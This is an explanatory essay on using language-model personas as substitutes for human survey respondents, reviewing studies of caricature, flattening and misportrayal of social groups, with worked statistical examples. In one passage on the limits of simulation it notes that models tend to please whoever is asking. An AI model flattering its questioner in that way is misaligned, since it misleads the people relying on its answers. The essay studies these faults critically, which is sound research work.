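# Caricature and flattening when language models speak for groups and worldviews

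## What can go wrong when a model speaks as a member of a group

Large language models can answer questions as if they were someone else, and some pollsters, companies and social scientists now use these answers instead of asking people. In the summer of 2023, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, told OpenAI's GPT-4 to speak from the perspective of a person with impaired vision living in America and asked for that person's thoughts on immigration. The question mentioned legal status, border security and family-based migration, and had nothing to do with eyesight. In GPT-4's answer, the person still saw the issue differently for "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border", and relied on sounds, words and feelings that others described. Some people with impaired vision might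 say this, but it is odd that the disability takes up so much of an answer about immigration.

The instruction behind this reply is a persona prompt, which is text that tells a model to answer as a person with stated attributes, such as age, party or religion. It may be a single line, as here, or a life story. Companies also use persona prompts for market research. Mother Jones' *Polling has an AI respondent problem* (2026) gives the example of a soda maker that wants to know how a 50-year-old white man from Oregon feels about cherry cola, and can now buy an answer from a firm whose model responds as him.

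A description can change a model's answer because developers first train the model on a vast body of text to predict each next word from the words before it. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), "home" is likely to follow "Can you come" and "bananas" is not, but changing "come" to "eat" reverses that. A persona prompt shifts the odds in the same way. Developers then train the model further to follow requests and give answers that people rate highly, which makes it an instruction-tuned model, the kind most people use. Neither step gives the model a population to draw from. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (Madden, 2025) gives the example of a 30-year-old Midwestern farmer. The model imitates what such a person might say, based on traces in its training text, rather than selecting a real farmer.

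### Silicon sampling

Silicon sampling means having a model answer a survey under many persona prompts and treating the answers as if they came from a sample of a population. Argyle and colleagues introduced the method with GPT-3, a model from 2020. They wrote a short first-person backstory for each of a set of real respondents to American surveys and had GPT-3 continue the text. One backstory describes a young, upper-class white man who is conservative and strongly Republican, and it stops where he is about to list four words for people who support the Democratic Party. GPT-3 completed the list with "liberal", "socialist", "communist" and "atheist".

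Borrowing real respondents solves a statistical problem. The people who write on the internet are not a fair cross-section of voters, so a model without a persona reflects the wrong mix. Write V for a vote and B for a backstory. The share of the population that votes a given way is then

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B), summed over all backstories,

that is, the chance of the vote given each backstory, weighted by how common the backstory is. A representative survey supplies P(B). The model supplies P(V | B), and nothing in the procedure corrects that term if it is wrong. Argyle and colleagues state this condition themselves: the method works as long as the model gets the conditional distribution right.

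Current versions give the model much more information. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) describes a design in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 plays a "digital twin" of every respondent to a real survey, with 6,700 twins for the largest of three surveys. Each twin's profile included details such as the person's marital status, county of residence and 2024 vote. Pew added 71 items from an earlier political survey that the same person had taken, and a set of observations about the person that a second model, GPT-5.1, wrote in the role of a social scientist. The twin then took the survey one question at a time, with its earlier answers in view. Even so, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (Smith, 2026) reports that the twins tended to exaggerate the differences between demographic subgroups and to make some responses nearly universal.

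In both designs, each call to the model stands for one person's answer. This assumes that each call works like a random draw from all the answers such a person might give, as Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) explain in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) contrasts this "slow" mode with a "fast" one, where a single elaborate prompt produces many responses at once.

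The method is already used outside research, and readers can't always tell. In March 2026 the news site Axios cited a figure for how many people trust their doctors and nurses. The figure came from people simulated by a start-up called Aaru, but according to *It's kind of like magic* (Key, 2026), the article did not say so at first.

### Caricature, flattening and misportrayal

A caricature exaggerates the traits that set a group apart from others. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) draws on writing about caricature in art to define it by two criteria. The portrayal must individuate, meaning that it is distinguishable from a portrayal of nobody in particular, and it must exaggerate. Individuation alone is not a fault, since groups do differ on some subjects and a good portrayal should show those differences. A complete distortion is not a caricature, because a caricature keeps some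 likeness to its subject.

Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write forum comments on how to read guitar music. As "a man", it praised a guide for its step-by-step explanations. As "a nonbinary person", it wrote about an empowering journey beyond the limits of gender and included very little about reading music.

That comment exaggerates by giving most of its space to one trait, whereas an answer on a survey scale can exaggerate only by sitting too far toward one end. In *Directionality and representativeness are differentiable components of stereotypes in large language models*, Nicolas and Caliskan (2024) found that where a stereotype falls on a trait and how much of the stereotype concerns that trait can vary separately. They asked GPT-3.5, an older model, for the characteristics that American culture associates with various groups. Its associations with Christians and with Hindus were about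 equally warm, but warmth made up more of what it listed for Christians. Across all the groups, how warm a stereotype was explained only about 5% of the variation in how much of it concerned warmth. A researcher who checks only where answers fall on a scale could therefore miss the guitar problem.

Flattening means portraying the members of a group as more alike than they are. When Wang and colleagues collected 100 answers from GPT-4 answering as a person of one identity and sorted them onto a five-point scale, the answers tended to cover only three points. When asked what it is like to be nonbinary, the models often wrote about the difficulty of having people ignore their pronouns. But one human participant wrote that it was complicated, and that either "he" or "they" was fine.

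A model misportrays a group when its answers as a member are closer to what outsiders say about the group than to what members say. To detect this, Wang and colleagues compared the model's answers with two sets of human answers for each of 16 identities, 100 from members and 100 from non-members who tried to answer as a member would. When the model answered as a person with impaired vision, its answers were closer to those of the non-members.

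These faults often occur together, but flattening can also occur alone, and Wang and colleagues' results include a fairly clean case. In two annotation tasks, people and models either judged whether a message was offensive or rewrote a complaint in a positive light. The personas barely differed from one another, so there was little to exaggerate, and they showed no tendency to side with the outsiders, but their answers were still less varied than people's.

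A model can caricature a group without misportraying or flattening it. Suppose a model learned about a political party mostly from its keenest activists. It would overstate what sets the party apart, but in members' own words, and perhaps with as much disagreement as there is in the whole party. Misportrayal occurs by itself when a model repeats a mistake that outsiders make about a group and the mistake doesn't exaggerate what is distinctive about the group.

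### A worked example

Suppose two groups of equal size answer a question on a seven-point scale. One group averages 3 and the other 4. The standard deviation, roughly how far a typical member is from the group's average, is 1.5 in each group. When a model plays members of both groups, its answers average 2.5 and 4.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each.

The overall average is 3.5 in both cases, so a pollster who looks only at that figure sees no error. But the gap between the groups has doubled, from 1 point to 2, and the standardised gap, which is the gap divided by the standard deviation within a group, has risen from 0.67 to 4. If answers follow a bell curve, a random member of the higher group gives a higher answer than a random member of the lower group about 68% of the time among real people, and more than 99% of the time among the model's simulated people.

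Variance, the average squared distance from the mean, makes it possible to say where the differences lie. The variance of a whole population splits exactly into two parts: the variance within groups, which reflects how members differ from their own group's average, and the variance between groups, which reflects how the group averages differ from the overall average. With two equal groups, each average lies half the gap away from the overall average, so

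total variance = (standard deviation within a group)² + (half the gap)².

For the real people, the total is 2.25 + 0.25 = 2.5. Group membership accounts for 0.25 of that, or 10%, and disagreement among people of the same group accounts for the other 90%. For the model, the total is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25, half as large, and group membership accounts for 80% of it. Someone's group is therefore a much better predictor of their answer in the model's version than in the real population.

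Each row of the table covers a single fault. For the misportrayal row, we assume that outsiders believe both groups sit one point higher on the scale than they do, and that the model repeats this belief.

| Case | Group averages | Standard deviation within groups | Standardised gap | Total variance | Share between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 3 and 4 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 2.5 | 10% |
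| Flattening alone | 3 and 4 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Caricature alone | 2.5 and 4.5 | 1.5 | 1.33 | 3.25 | 31% |
| Flattening and caricature (the model above) | 2.5 and 4.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 1.25 | 80% |
| The same, with a wider gap | 2 and 5 | 0.5 | 6 | 2.5 | 90% |
| Misportrayal alone | 4 and 5 | 1.5 | 0.67 | 2.5 | 10% |

Flattening alone triples the standardised gap and raises the share of variance between groups from 10% to 50%, even though both group averages are correct. A high share therefore doesn't prove that a model has pushed the groups apart. Showing that requires the averages themselves, in points on the scale. The case with the wider gap is harder to detect because its overall average and total variance both match the real population. A researcher who checked only those two figures would accept a sample in which almost all disagreement within the groups has vanished. In the last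 row, every measure of spread is correct but both group averages are wrong.

### What to compare a portrayal with

The obvious standard for a model's answers is how members of the group answer the same questions. This is the only test for flattening, which is defined by how much real members differ. But asking people is expensive, and silicon sampling exists largely to avoid doing so. It is also increasingly uncertain whether the responses come from people. In Wang and colleagues' study, one researcher read eight sets of 100 supposedly human responses and judged that as many as 8 in a set had probably come from a language model.

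Outsiders' guesses show whether a model's errors resemble those outsiders make, which is evidence about where the errors come from. The guesses are less informative when they hardly differ from members' own answers, and Wang and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the two in many of their comparisons.

Another method, used by Cheng and colleagues, needs no human answers. It compares the persona's answer with the model's answer when the prompt names no persona. On their scale, 0 means the comment resembles one on the same topic by an unspecified "person", and 1 means it resembles one by the persona with no topic given. The nonbinary guitarist scores high because the comment reads like one about being nonbinary in general. The method costs little and works for any topic, including those no survey has covered.

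But the unspecified person is not a neutral baseline. As Cheng and colleagues point out, English speakers often take "person" to mean a man, and web text has the same slant, so the "man" persona may score low partly because the baseline was already close to it. A portrayal with a low score can also still be stereotyped. Their "woman" persona had some of the lowest caricature scores, yet with no topic given, it wrote enthusiastically about a new vacuum cleaner. And a high score shows how far the persona moved the model's output from the baseline, but not whether real members of the group differ from it in the same way.

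Researchers who have made these comparisons disagree about how good the portrayals are. Argyle and colleagues argue that a suitably prompted model reproduces the patterns of belief of many human subgroups, which they call algorithmic fidelity, so it can stand in for those subgroups in at least some research. Wang and colleagues argue that models usually portray groups from the outside and as more uniform than they are, because training text is rarely labelled with who wrote it and training rewards the most likely continuation. A third view, supported by Jang and colleagues' experiments, is that a model may have learned quite well how a group's opinions vary and still answer each time as its typical member, so the persona's attributes determine the model's answers far more than they determine real people's (over-determination).

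## The view that models know groups well enough to stand in for them

Argyle and colleagues argue that a language model trained on text by all sorts of people has picked up many biases, including opposing ones, and that a persona prompt selects among them. People often treat bias instead as a single lean that should be corrected. When GPT-3 continued the backstory of an extremely liberal Hispanic man, its four words for Republicans were "ignorant", "racist", "misogynist" and "homophobic". When it wrote as a strong Republican, it called Democrats communists. Both answers would be failures in an assistant meant to be fair-minded, but a political scientist who studies how partisans regard each other needs both, provided that real partisans write the same things.

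Whether they do is a question of algorithmic fidelity, for which Argyle and colleagues set four criteria:

1. Readers can't tell the model's answers from people's. Argyle and colleagues call this a social science Turing test, after Alan Turing's proposal to judge a machine by whether it can pass for a person in conversation.
2. Readers can work out key facts about the persona from the answer alone (backward continuity).
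3. The answer follows naturally from the persona prompt in form, tone and content (forward continuity).
4. Ideas, demographics and behaviour go together in the model's answers as they do in people's (pattern correspondence).

"Out of One, Many" sets no numerical thresholds for its criteria, since the right statistic depends on the data, and asks instead for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups. This is reasonable for a new method, but it makes the claim hard to refute with a single bad result. A model could also meet the first three criteria while flattening a group, because each answer could look human and suit its persona even if a hundred of them were nearly identical. Only the fourth criterion, pattern correspondence, can detect this, because flattening makes the link between people's attributes and their answers too strong.

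### What GPT-3 could do

Argyle and colleagues hired 2,873 people to judge 7,675 word lists, some written by survey respondents and some by GPT-3 with matching backstories. The judges thought that a human had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They rated about 40% of each kind as extreme. Four words give a judge little evidence, so this is a fairly easy version of the Turing test.

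The judges also guessed each writer's party. They were right for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, while random guessing would have been right 33% of the time. GPT-3 did somewhat worse than people on backward continuity. But the result is evidence against caricature, at least for this task, since a caricatured partisan should be easier to recognise than a real one.

The second test used the American National Election Studies, a major academic survey of voters, for 2012, 2016 and 2020. The backstories gave each respondent's race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance and whether they discussed politics with family and friends. Argyle and colleagues then had GPT-3 complete a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probability of each candidate's name. On average, GPT-3 put the Republican share of the two-party vote at 39.1% in 2012,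 43.2% in 2016 and 47.2% in 2020, compared with 40.4%, 47.7% and 41.2% among the respondents themselves. Argyle and colleagues consider these errors relatively small, but the six-point error in 2020 is more than large enough to predict the wrong winner in a close election. GPT-3 also underestimated the Republican share in 2012 and 2016 but overestimated it in 2020, so a researcher couldn't have corrected the errors by subtracting a constant.

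They then counted each simulated person as a vote for whichever candidate GPT-3 gave the higher probability, and compared that vote with the vote of the real person the backstory described. The table gives the share of matching votes and, in brackets, the tetrachoric correlation, which estimates how closely two underlying leanings are related when each is recorded only as a yes or a no.

| Group | 2012 | 2016 | 2020 |
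|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sample | 85% (0.90) | 87% (0.92) | 89% (0.94) |
| Strong partisans | 97% (0.99) | 97% (1.00) | 97% (1.00) |
| Weak partisans | 74% (0.73) | 74% (0.71) | 82% (0.84) |
| Independents | 59% (0.31) | 62% (0.41) | 53% (0.02) |
| Black respondents | 97% (0.71) | 96% (0.87) | 94% (0.81) |

The 2020 column matters most because GPT-3's training text ended in 2019. The match for the whole sample was no worse in 2020. However, the backstories stated each person's party, and a simple rule that partisans vote for their own party would also do very well. That rule doesn't help with independents, and in 2020 GPT-3 did little better than a coin toss with them. Argyle and colleagues reply that independents are also especially hard for political scientists to predict, because they know and care less about politics and feel more torn between the parties.

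The third test is the most relevant to the dispute in the rest of the field. Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 a person's answers to eleven survey questions and had it supply the twelfth. They then measured the association between each pair of items with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (complete association). The human and GPT-3 figures differed by an average of only 0.026. If the stated attributes had fixed GPT-3's answers far more tightly than they fix people's, its associations should have been much stronger than the human ones. An average can hide errors in both directions, but this result is evidence that over-determination is not inevitable. However, GPT-3 had only been trained to continue text, and few people use such models now.

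### Predicting the results of experiments

GPT-3's results are now mainly of historical interest, and newer models have made it possible to test something different, which is how well a model forecasts an experiment's results. *Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) compared forecasts for one large experiment on emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts correlated with the real effects at 0.89, compared with 0.87 for those of 119 experts and 0.07 for those of GPT-3.5, the model just before GPT-4.

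The main evidence of this kind covers 70 survey experiments. A survey experiment randomly assigns people to see different texts and compares their answers. The treatment effect is the difference in average answers between, say, people who saw a message about vaccines and people who didn't. To predict it, the researchers gave GPT-4 the materials, the answer scale and profiles of imaginary participants that listed their age, education, ethnicity, gender, party and ideology. They then averaged the simulated answers for each condition and subtracted one average from the other.

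In the working paper *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues reported a correlation of 0.85 between the effects GPT-4 predicted and the actual effects, at least as good as human forecasters achieved. That version covered 476 effects and 105,165 participants in nationally representative American samples. The correlation was 0.90 for studies that were still unpublished when GPT-4's training text ended, so memory of published results can't explain the success. The team published a revised version in *Nature* in July 2026, with almost 120,000 participants, and again found a strong correlation.

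A high correlation between predicted and actual treatment effects doesn't show that a model gets the level of a group's opinion right. If a model makes everyone half a point too favourable to vaccines, the error is the same in both conditions of an experiment and disappears when researchers subtract one from the other. The same error would spoil an estimate of how many people favour vaccines.

Correlation is also unaffected by scale. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is perfect. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, notes in a commentary on the *Nature* paper that GPT-4 ranked treatments well but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Human forecasters also overestimated the effects, according to *Kann KI das Verhalten von Menschen vorhersagen?*, a report on the study in the German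 newspaper taz. The number of participants an experiment needs is inversely proportional to the square of the effect size, so a researcher who believes an effect is twice its true size will recruit a quarter of the people required.

Halving every prediction would not be a safe correction. In *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments*, Hoq and Weninger (2026) gave several models a standard experiment on how accurate people think a claim is. The models reproduced the direction of several effects, but the sizes varied from model to model. Models can also underestimate effects. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (2026) cites work on headline experiments at the website Upworthy in which raw model outputs recovered only 39% of the real effect. taz reports that GPT-4's predictions were considerably less accurate for a separate set of 15 very large studies,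 though still about as good as those of expert forecasters.

When a model stands in for groups, its accuracy within subgroups matters more than its overall accuracy. Bickley describes GPT-4's performance as broadly good across demographic groups, with some differences in favour of white and Republican samples. This is encouraging because models are usually expected to serve left-leaning groups best. But predicting an effect within each group is easier than predicting how the effect differs between groups. In *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) reran 156 psychology and management experiments with GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. The models reproduced 73–81% of the main effects but only 46–63% of the interactions, which are effects that depend on another factor, as when a message persuades one party's voters and not the other's. Not all of these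 interactions concern social groups, but the results suggest that models are better at predicting whether something works than which people it works for.

Language models show a similar weakness in predicting the results of field experiments, which observe what people do in ordinary settings. In *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, Chen, Hu and Lu (2025) report 78% accuracy across 276 experiments, with worse results where the subject was ethnicity, social norms or an ethical dilemma. Those are subjects on which one would most want to know what different groups think.

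Some researchers now rule out memorisation by recording a model's predictions before the human answers exist. TechRadar's *Researchers found GPT-4 could anticipate human responses* describes a study in which GPT-4 predicted the average answers of 600 people to personality questions months before anyone had answered them. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to a local survey in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* They built simulated respondents from 1,271 people who took part in 2025 and registered GPT-4.1's predictions for 22 questions that were new in 2026. They ranked the questions by average answer, by variance and by the differences between subgroups. A survey designer needs to know which questions nearly everyone will answer the same way, and an approximate ranking is enough for that.

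### Buying intentions

Companies also care about rankings, because they often want to know which of several products to launch. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), Maier and co-authors tested models on this against 57 consumer surveys with 9,300 human responses. A Likert rating is a choice on a short scale, here of how likely someone is to buy a product. The researchers had the model play a customer and reply in words, instead of using the obvious method of asking for a number. They then converted each reply into a rating by measuring how close its meaning was to that of sample statements for each point on the scale.

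They wanted another method because asking the model directly for numerical ratings gave unrealistic results. When GPT-4o was shown images of the products and rated them this way, its average ratings correlated with real customers' averages at 0.66. But the similarity between its spread of ratings and the real spread was only 0.26, where 1 would be a perfect match. Its average rating was 2.96 and varied little between product surveys (standard deviation 0.11). So its ratings roughly tracked which products people preferred, but it gave nearly every product the same middling score.

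The paper claims that written replies preserve the ranking and restore a realistic spread. If that is right, some of the models' apparent ignorance comes from how researchers collect their answers, which supports the view that the models have the knowledge. However, the authors work in industry and have commercial reasons to want cheap simulated customers to succeed, so independent replication would be useful. Buying intentions are also an easier case than political or religious identity, because few people feel misrepresented by an error about consumer products.

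### What further training does

GPT-3 could write "racist" and "communist" when simulating partisans because nobody had trained it to avoid offensive language. Developers of later, instruction-tuned models usually also train them to avoid offensive or harmful output, which researchers call alignment. Several of the researchers behind the GPT-3 study contributed to *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025), which compares aligned and unaligned versions of six open-source models. It concludes that alignment helps with some simulation tasks and harms others, and that researchers should choose a model for each project accordingly.

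Both could be true. A survey needs answers in a fixed format, and a model that follows instructions is more likely to pick one of five options than to write a story. But a faithful portrayal of a prejudiced or misinformed person has to include the prejudice or misinformation, which alignment discourages. A researcher who studies hostility between parties might therefore do better with an older or less aligned model. This complicates any general claim that newer models are better stand-ins, and a successful test of one version of a model doesn't show that the next version will work as well. Bickley adds that companies can change or retire a commercial model without notice, after which nobody can repeat the work.

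### Whether the faults are fixable

Defenders of simulation readily admit its faults. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), by Jacy Reese Anthis and co-authors, sets the demanding goal of producing data that researchers can verify and then use as if it came from human subjects. The paper accepts that current models fall short because their answers vary too little, carry biases, tend to please whoever is asking and generalise poorly to new situations. But it argues that these problems are tractable and that researchers can work on them separately. It also argues that rough early methods have done well enough to justify the effort, and that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies. *Social Science Moves In Silico*, a July 2025 article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reported that Anthis expected another year of work could bring substantial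 improvements.

That year has passed, and there has been some progress. One approach is to train models on people's actual answers instead of relying on prompts. In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*, Kolluri, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They report that in studies their best model had never seen, its predictions were 36% closer to the distribution of human answers than those of the model they started from. In *General Social Agents*, Manning and Horton (2026) used human play in a few simple games to build agents, then used them to predict how people would first play 1,500 different games. In a preregistered test, with the plan fixed in advance, these agents did better on average than standard game theory and agents with no such preparation.

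Yet *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* also cites a benchmark of 20 datasets on which the best models scored only 40.80 out of 100 for matching groups' answers. Pew's digital twins still exaggerated the differences between groups in 2026, despite profiles far richer than GPT-3's backstories. The successful repairs all depend on large amounts of human data. They are good evidence that models can extend what researchers have learned from people to new questions, but weaker evidence that a model could replace people on a subject, or for a group, that nobody has studied.

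### What the view commits its holders to

Stated carefully, the view is that a particular model reproduces group-level patterns well enough for a stated use, on a subject where researchers have already checked it. Argyle and colleagues say that algorithmic fidelity doesn't imply an ability to simulate a specific person, and they did not expect each simulated answer to match the real one. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that digital twins don't yet replicate the views of the people they represent. That is a problem for firms that sell twins, but it doesn't count against this view, which is about groups. Agents that researchers build from long interviews also aim at more than the view requires.

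Argyle and colleagues also had modest uses in mind. A researcher might try out question wordings, choose between measures or look for relationships worth testing, all before paying human participants. Their word-list study cost $29 to run on GPT-3. In a later paper, *Arti-“fickle” Intelligence* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues urge researchers to focus on what they can infer about real people from model output, with validation as the central example. Without such checks, errors could compound. Josef Brüderl, a Munich sociologist quoted in taz, fears that findings from simulated data will go into the next generation of simulated data.

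Sun and Shaw (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, distinguish methods that offer statistical guarantees from attempts to make simulated and human answers interchangeable through better prompts or more training. Such attempts are useful for exploration but can't guarantee a valid result. *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* also favours using model predictions alongside human answers instead of as substitutes.

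A simple version of the combined method works as follows. Researchers have the model predict an answer for every member of a large population, survey a random sample of real people from it, and calculate

estimate = average prediction for the population + average of (real answer − prediction) in the sample.

Suppose the model predicts 60% support for a policy in the whole population. Among the 500 people in the sample, it predicts 59%, but only 51% support the policy. The correction is −8 points, which gives an estimate of 52%. Any consistent error in the model cancels out, so the estimate is sound even if the model is poor. If the predictions are good, the estimate is also more precise than one based on the 500 answers alone.

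The gain in precision depends on how well the predictions track differences between people. In the example of the two groups on a seven-point scale, group membership accounted for 10% of the variance in real answers. A model that predicted exactly the group average for each person could remove only that 10%. Researchers would then need 900 real respondents to match the precision of 1,000 without the model.

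## The view that training makes models portray groups from the outside

GPT-4's success at forecasting experiments has mostly been in predicting average answers on fixed scales, and Wang and colleagues don't dispute that success. They chose questions on which social groups differ, let people and models answer in their own words, and compared individual answers as well as averages. They argue that models are likely to do poorly on such questions because the text they learn from lacks the information needed to portray groups faithfully.

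### How training could produce an outside view

Most text on the internet doesn't state its author's identity. A blind woman who reviews a restaurant may never mention that she is blind, so a model can't learn from her review what blind women think of restaurants. Text that does contain the words "a blind person" is often about blind people, and its author may well be sighted. A persona prompt contains the same words, so the model tends to draw on text about the group. Wang and colleagues claim only that outsiders are at least as likely as members to have written such text.

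Wang and colleagues explain flattening differently. They argue that it comes from training models to minimise cross-entropy, an error score that is low when the model gave a high probability to the word that came next. In their view, this rewards the most likely wording and so erases differences within a group. A portrayal of "a woman" might then omit things that Black women say but White women don't.

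As a matter of mathematics, though, cross-entropy doesn't favour uniform answers. Suppose that 60% of the passages that begin in a certain way continue with "yes" and 40% with "no". If the model gives "yes" a probability of p, its average error is

−0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p).

The average loss is smallest at p = 0.6, where it equals 0.67. A model that nearly always answered "yes", with p = 0.99, would have a loss of 1.85. Training therefore pushes the model towards the mixture of answers in the text and penalises it heavily for dropping the less common answer.

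Models could still produce flat portrayals if their training text is flat. People tend to see other groups as more uniform than their own, so if outsiders wrote most of the passages that name a group, a model that reproduced those passages perfectly would also make the group too uniform. Flattening would then have the same cause as misportrayal, and the argument about cross-entropy would not be needed to explain it.

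Wang and colleagues restrict their claim to models whose first stage of training is the usual kind, which maximises the likelihood of online text. They make no claim about models whose developers build human feedback into that stage, or train on a new dataset that records who wrote each passage. They expect the faults to persist in newer models as long as the usual kind of training continues.

### Comparing models with members and outsiders

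Wang and colleagues defined their 16 American identities by race, gender, race and gender together, age, or disability, and recruited 3,200 people from inside and outside these groups. In July and August 2023 they put the same questions to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two small open models, Llama-2-Chat and Wizard Vicuna Uncensored. The developers of Wizard Vicuna Uncensored had removed moralising answers from its training examples.

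In one question, the researchers asked what it is like to be a member of the group in American society today. In others, they asked for political opinions on the topics where each set of identities differed most in a large election survey. These topics included healthcare and criminal justice for race, and immigration and gun regulation for gender.

The study converted each free-text answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For every answer from a model, it found the nearest answer by a member of the group and the nearest by an outsider. If the outsiders' answers were nearer on average, the portrayal resembled an outsider's imitation. The study first deleted phrases such as "as a woman" because they would have made the comparison trivial. Five further measures used overlapping words, other distances between embeddings, or ratings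 on a five-point scale. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons per group for each question.

On the question about life in America, the models were significantly closer to the outsiders in 23 of the 24 comparisons for a White person, 18 for a person with impaired vision and 16 for a non-binary person. On the two political questions, which gave 48 comparisons per group, the models were closer to the outsiders in 32 for a non-binary person, 27 each for a person with impaired vision and a member of Generation Z, 26 for a woman and only 15 for a White person.

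The score of 23 out of 24 shows that the result hardly depends on the choice of measure or model. This matters because there is no agreed way to measure the distance between two paragraphs. But the 23 are not separate confirmations, because all six measures use the same answers.

The annotation tasks showed no such effect, and Wang and colleagues conclude that personas probably do less harm in annotation and may be acceptable when a dataset is too expensive to label by hand. The more recent *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) gives reason for caution. The study had 23 open models rate the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments, with and without a demographic profile in the prompt. It then compared the probabilities each model gave to the five possible ratings with the ratings of real annotators who fitted the profile.

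Profiles brought instruction-tuned models closer to majority groups and took them further from minority groups, most of all when the models judged offensiveness. Because these effects were opposite, profiles made little difference when averaged over all groups. One example may illustrate the error, though it has very few annotators. Four women rated a comment that attacked male politicians for legislating about women's bodies. Two found it not offensive at all, one chose the middle of the scale and one found it very offensive. Told to judge as a woman, the largest Llama model put 84% of its probability on "not offensive at all".

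### Which groups the models make most alike

In Wang and colleagues' study, all four models' answers varied less than people's for nearly every identity and on nearly every measure. This finding doesn't show whether models flatten some groups more than others. Psychologists have found that people see members of groups with less power and status as more alike, and that those members often see themselves this way too.

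In *Large Language Models Portray Socially Subordinate Groups as More Homogeneous*, Lee, Montgomery and Lai (2024) looked for the same bias in GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT. They had it write 52,000 texts, each about 30 words long, on African, Asian, Hispanic and White American men and women, in 13 formats including biographies, horror stories and social media profiles. They then measured how similar each text was to every other text written from the same prompt.

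Texts about African Americans were more alike than those about White Americans by 0.33 standard deviations. The difference was 0.31 for Asian Americans and 0.18 for Hispanic Americans. Texts about women were more alike than those about men by only 0.04, and among White Americans there was no difference between the sexes. With almost 13 million pairs of texts, even a trivial difference would be statistically significant, so the size of a difference matters more than its significance. If similarity follows a bell curve, a difference of 0.33 means that a random pair of texts about African Americans is more alike than a random pair about White Americans roughly 60% of the time. This bias is modest, but the racial differences appeared under all six alternative measures of similarity.

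The study had no human-written texts for comparison, so it shows that GPT-3.5 treated the groups unequally but not how varied the texts about each group should have been. Also, most of the prompts asked for texts about a person, whereas a persona prompt asks the model to answer as that person.

Lee and Jeon (2025), in *Token Sampling Uncertainty Does Not Explain Homogeneity Bias in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison for Black and White Americans with six later models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. In five of the six, stories about Black people were more alike than stories about White people. The exception, a small open model called Chocolatine, showed the reverse.

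They then tested a possible explanation. A model writes by choosing one token, a word or part of a word, at a time from a list of candidates with different probabilities. Perhaps it has fewer live options when it writes about some groups. Lee and Jeon measured this with entropy,

H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the 20 likeliest candidates.

Entropy is 0 when one candidate is certain and 1 when two are equally likely. It didn't differ between men and women in any of the models. It was slightly lower for Black characters in DeepSeek V3, higher for them in Chocolatine, and about the same across races in most of the other models.

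Stories can therefore be more alike even when the choice of each word is just as open. For example, two of GPT-3.5's stories about African American men from the earlier study tell the same story in different words. In one, the hero "shattered stereotypes with his compassionate heart", and in the other he "defied stereotypes with his intelligence and compassion". However, Lee and Jeon's result concerns only the gap between groups and doesn't explain why models' answers are generally less varied than people's.

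### Names and temperature as remedies

If models portray groups from the outside because text seldom includes its author's race, identifying people by name might help, since text includes its author's name much more often. Wang and colleagues tested this for the four identities that combine race and gender, replacing "a Black man", for example, with Darnell Pierre or DeShawn Washington. For Black men and Black women, the names often brought the models' answers closer to what members of those groups said, with some exceptions, such as Black men on Llama-2. The names helped less for White men and women.

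This is some of the best evidence for the first half of the argument, because the theory suggested a remedy that partly worked. But names don't indicate whether someone is non-binary or has impaired vision, so the method can't help with two of the groups that the models misportrayed most consistently.

In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) tested personas identified by a title and surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez", on five newer open models. They separately tested an interview format, in which the persona states its race and gender in reply to an interviewer. Both reduced stereotyped wording. With explicit labels, Black personas often described themselves in terms of "resilience" and "strength", and other non-White personas dwelt on their "heritage". Hispanic personas sometimes answered English prompts in another language, which almost never happened with names.

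Using names helped less with opinions. Lutz and colleagues compared the models' answers to 100 survey questions with those of real Americans, on a measure where 0 is a perfect match and random answers score 0.25. The best model scored 0.14 whether it was told directly to answer as someone with a given surname or told the person's race and gender. The interview format with explicit labels improved this to 0.12. A name may therefore remove a stereotype without supplying the views that should replace it. A name can also mislead a model. One model took a Mr. Jeanbaptiste, whose surname is associated with Black Americans, for a history enthusiast from Paris.

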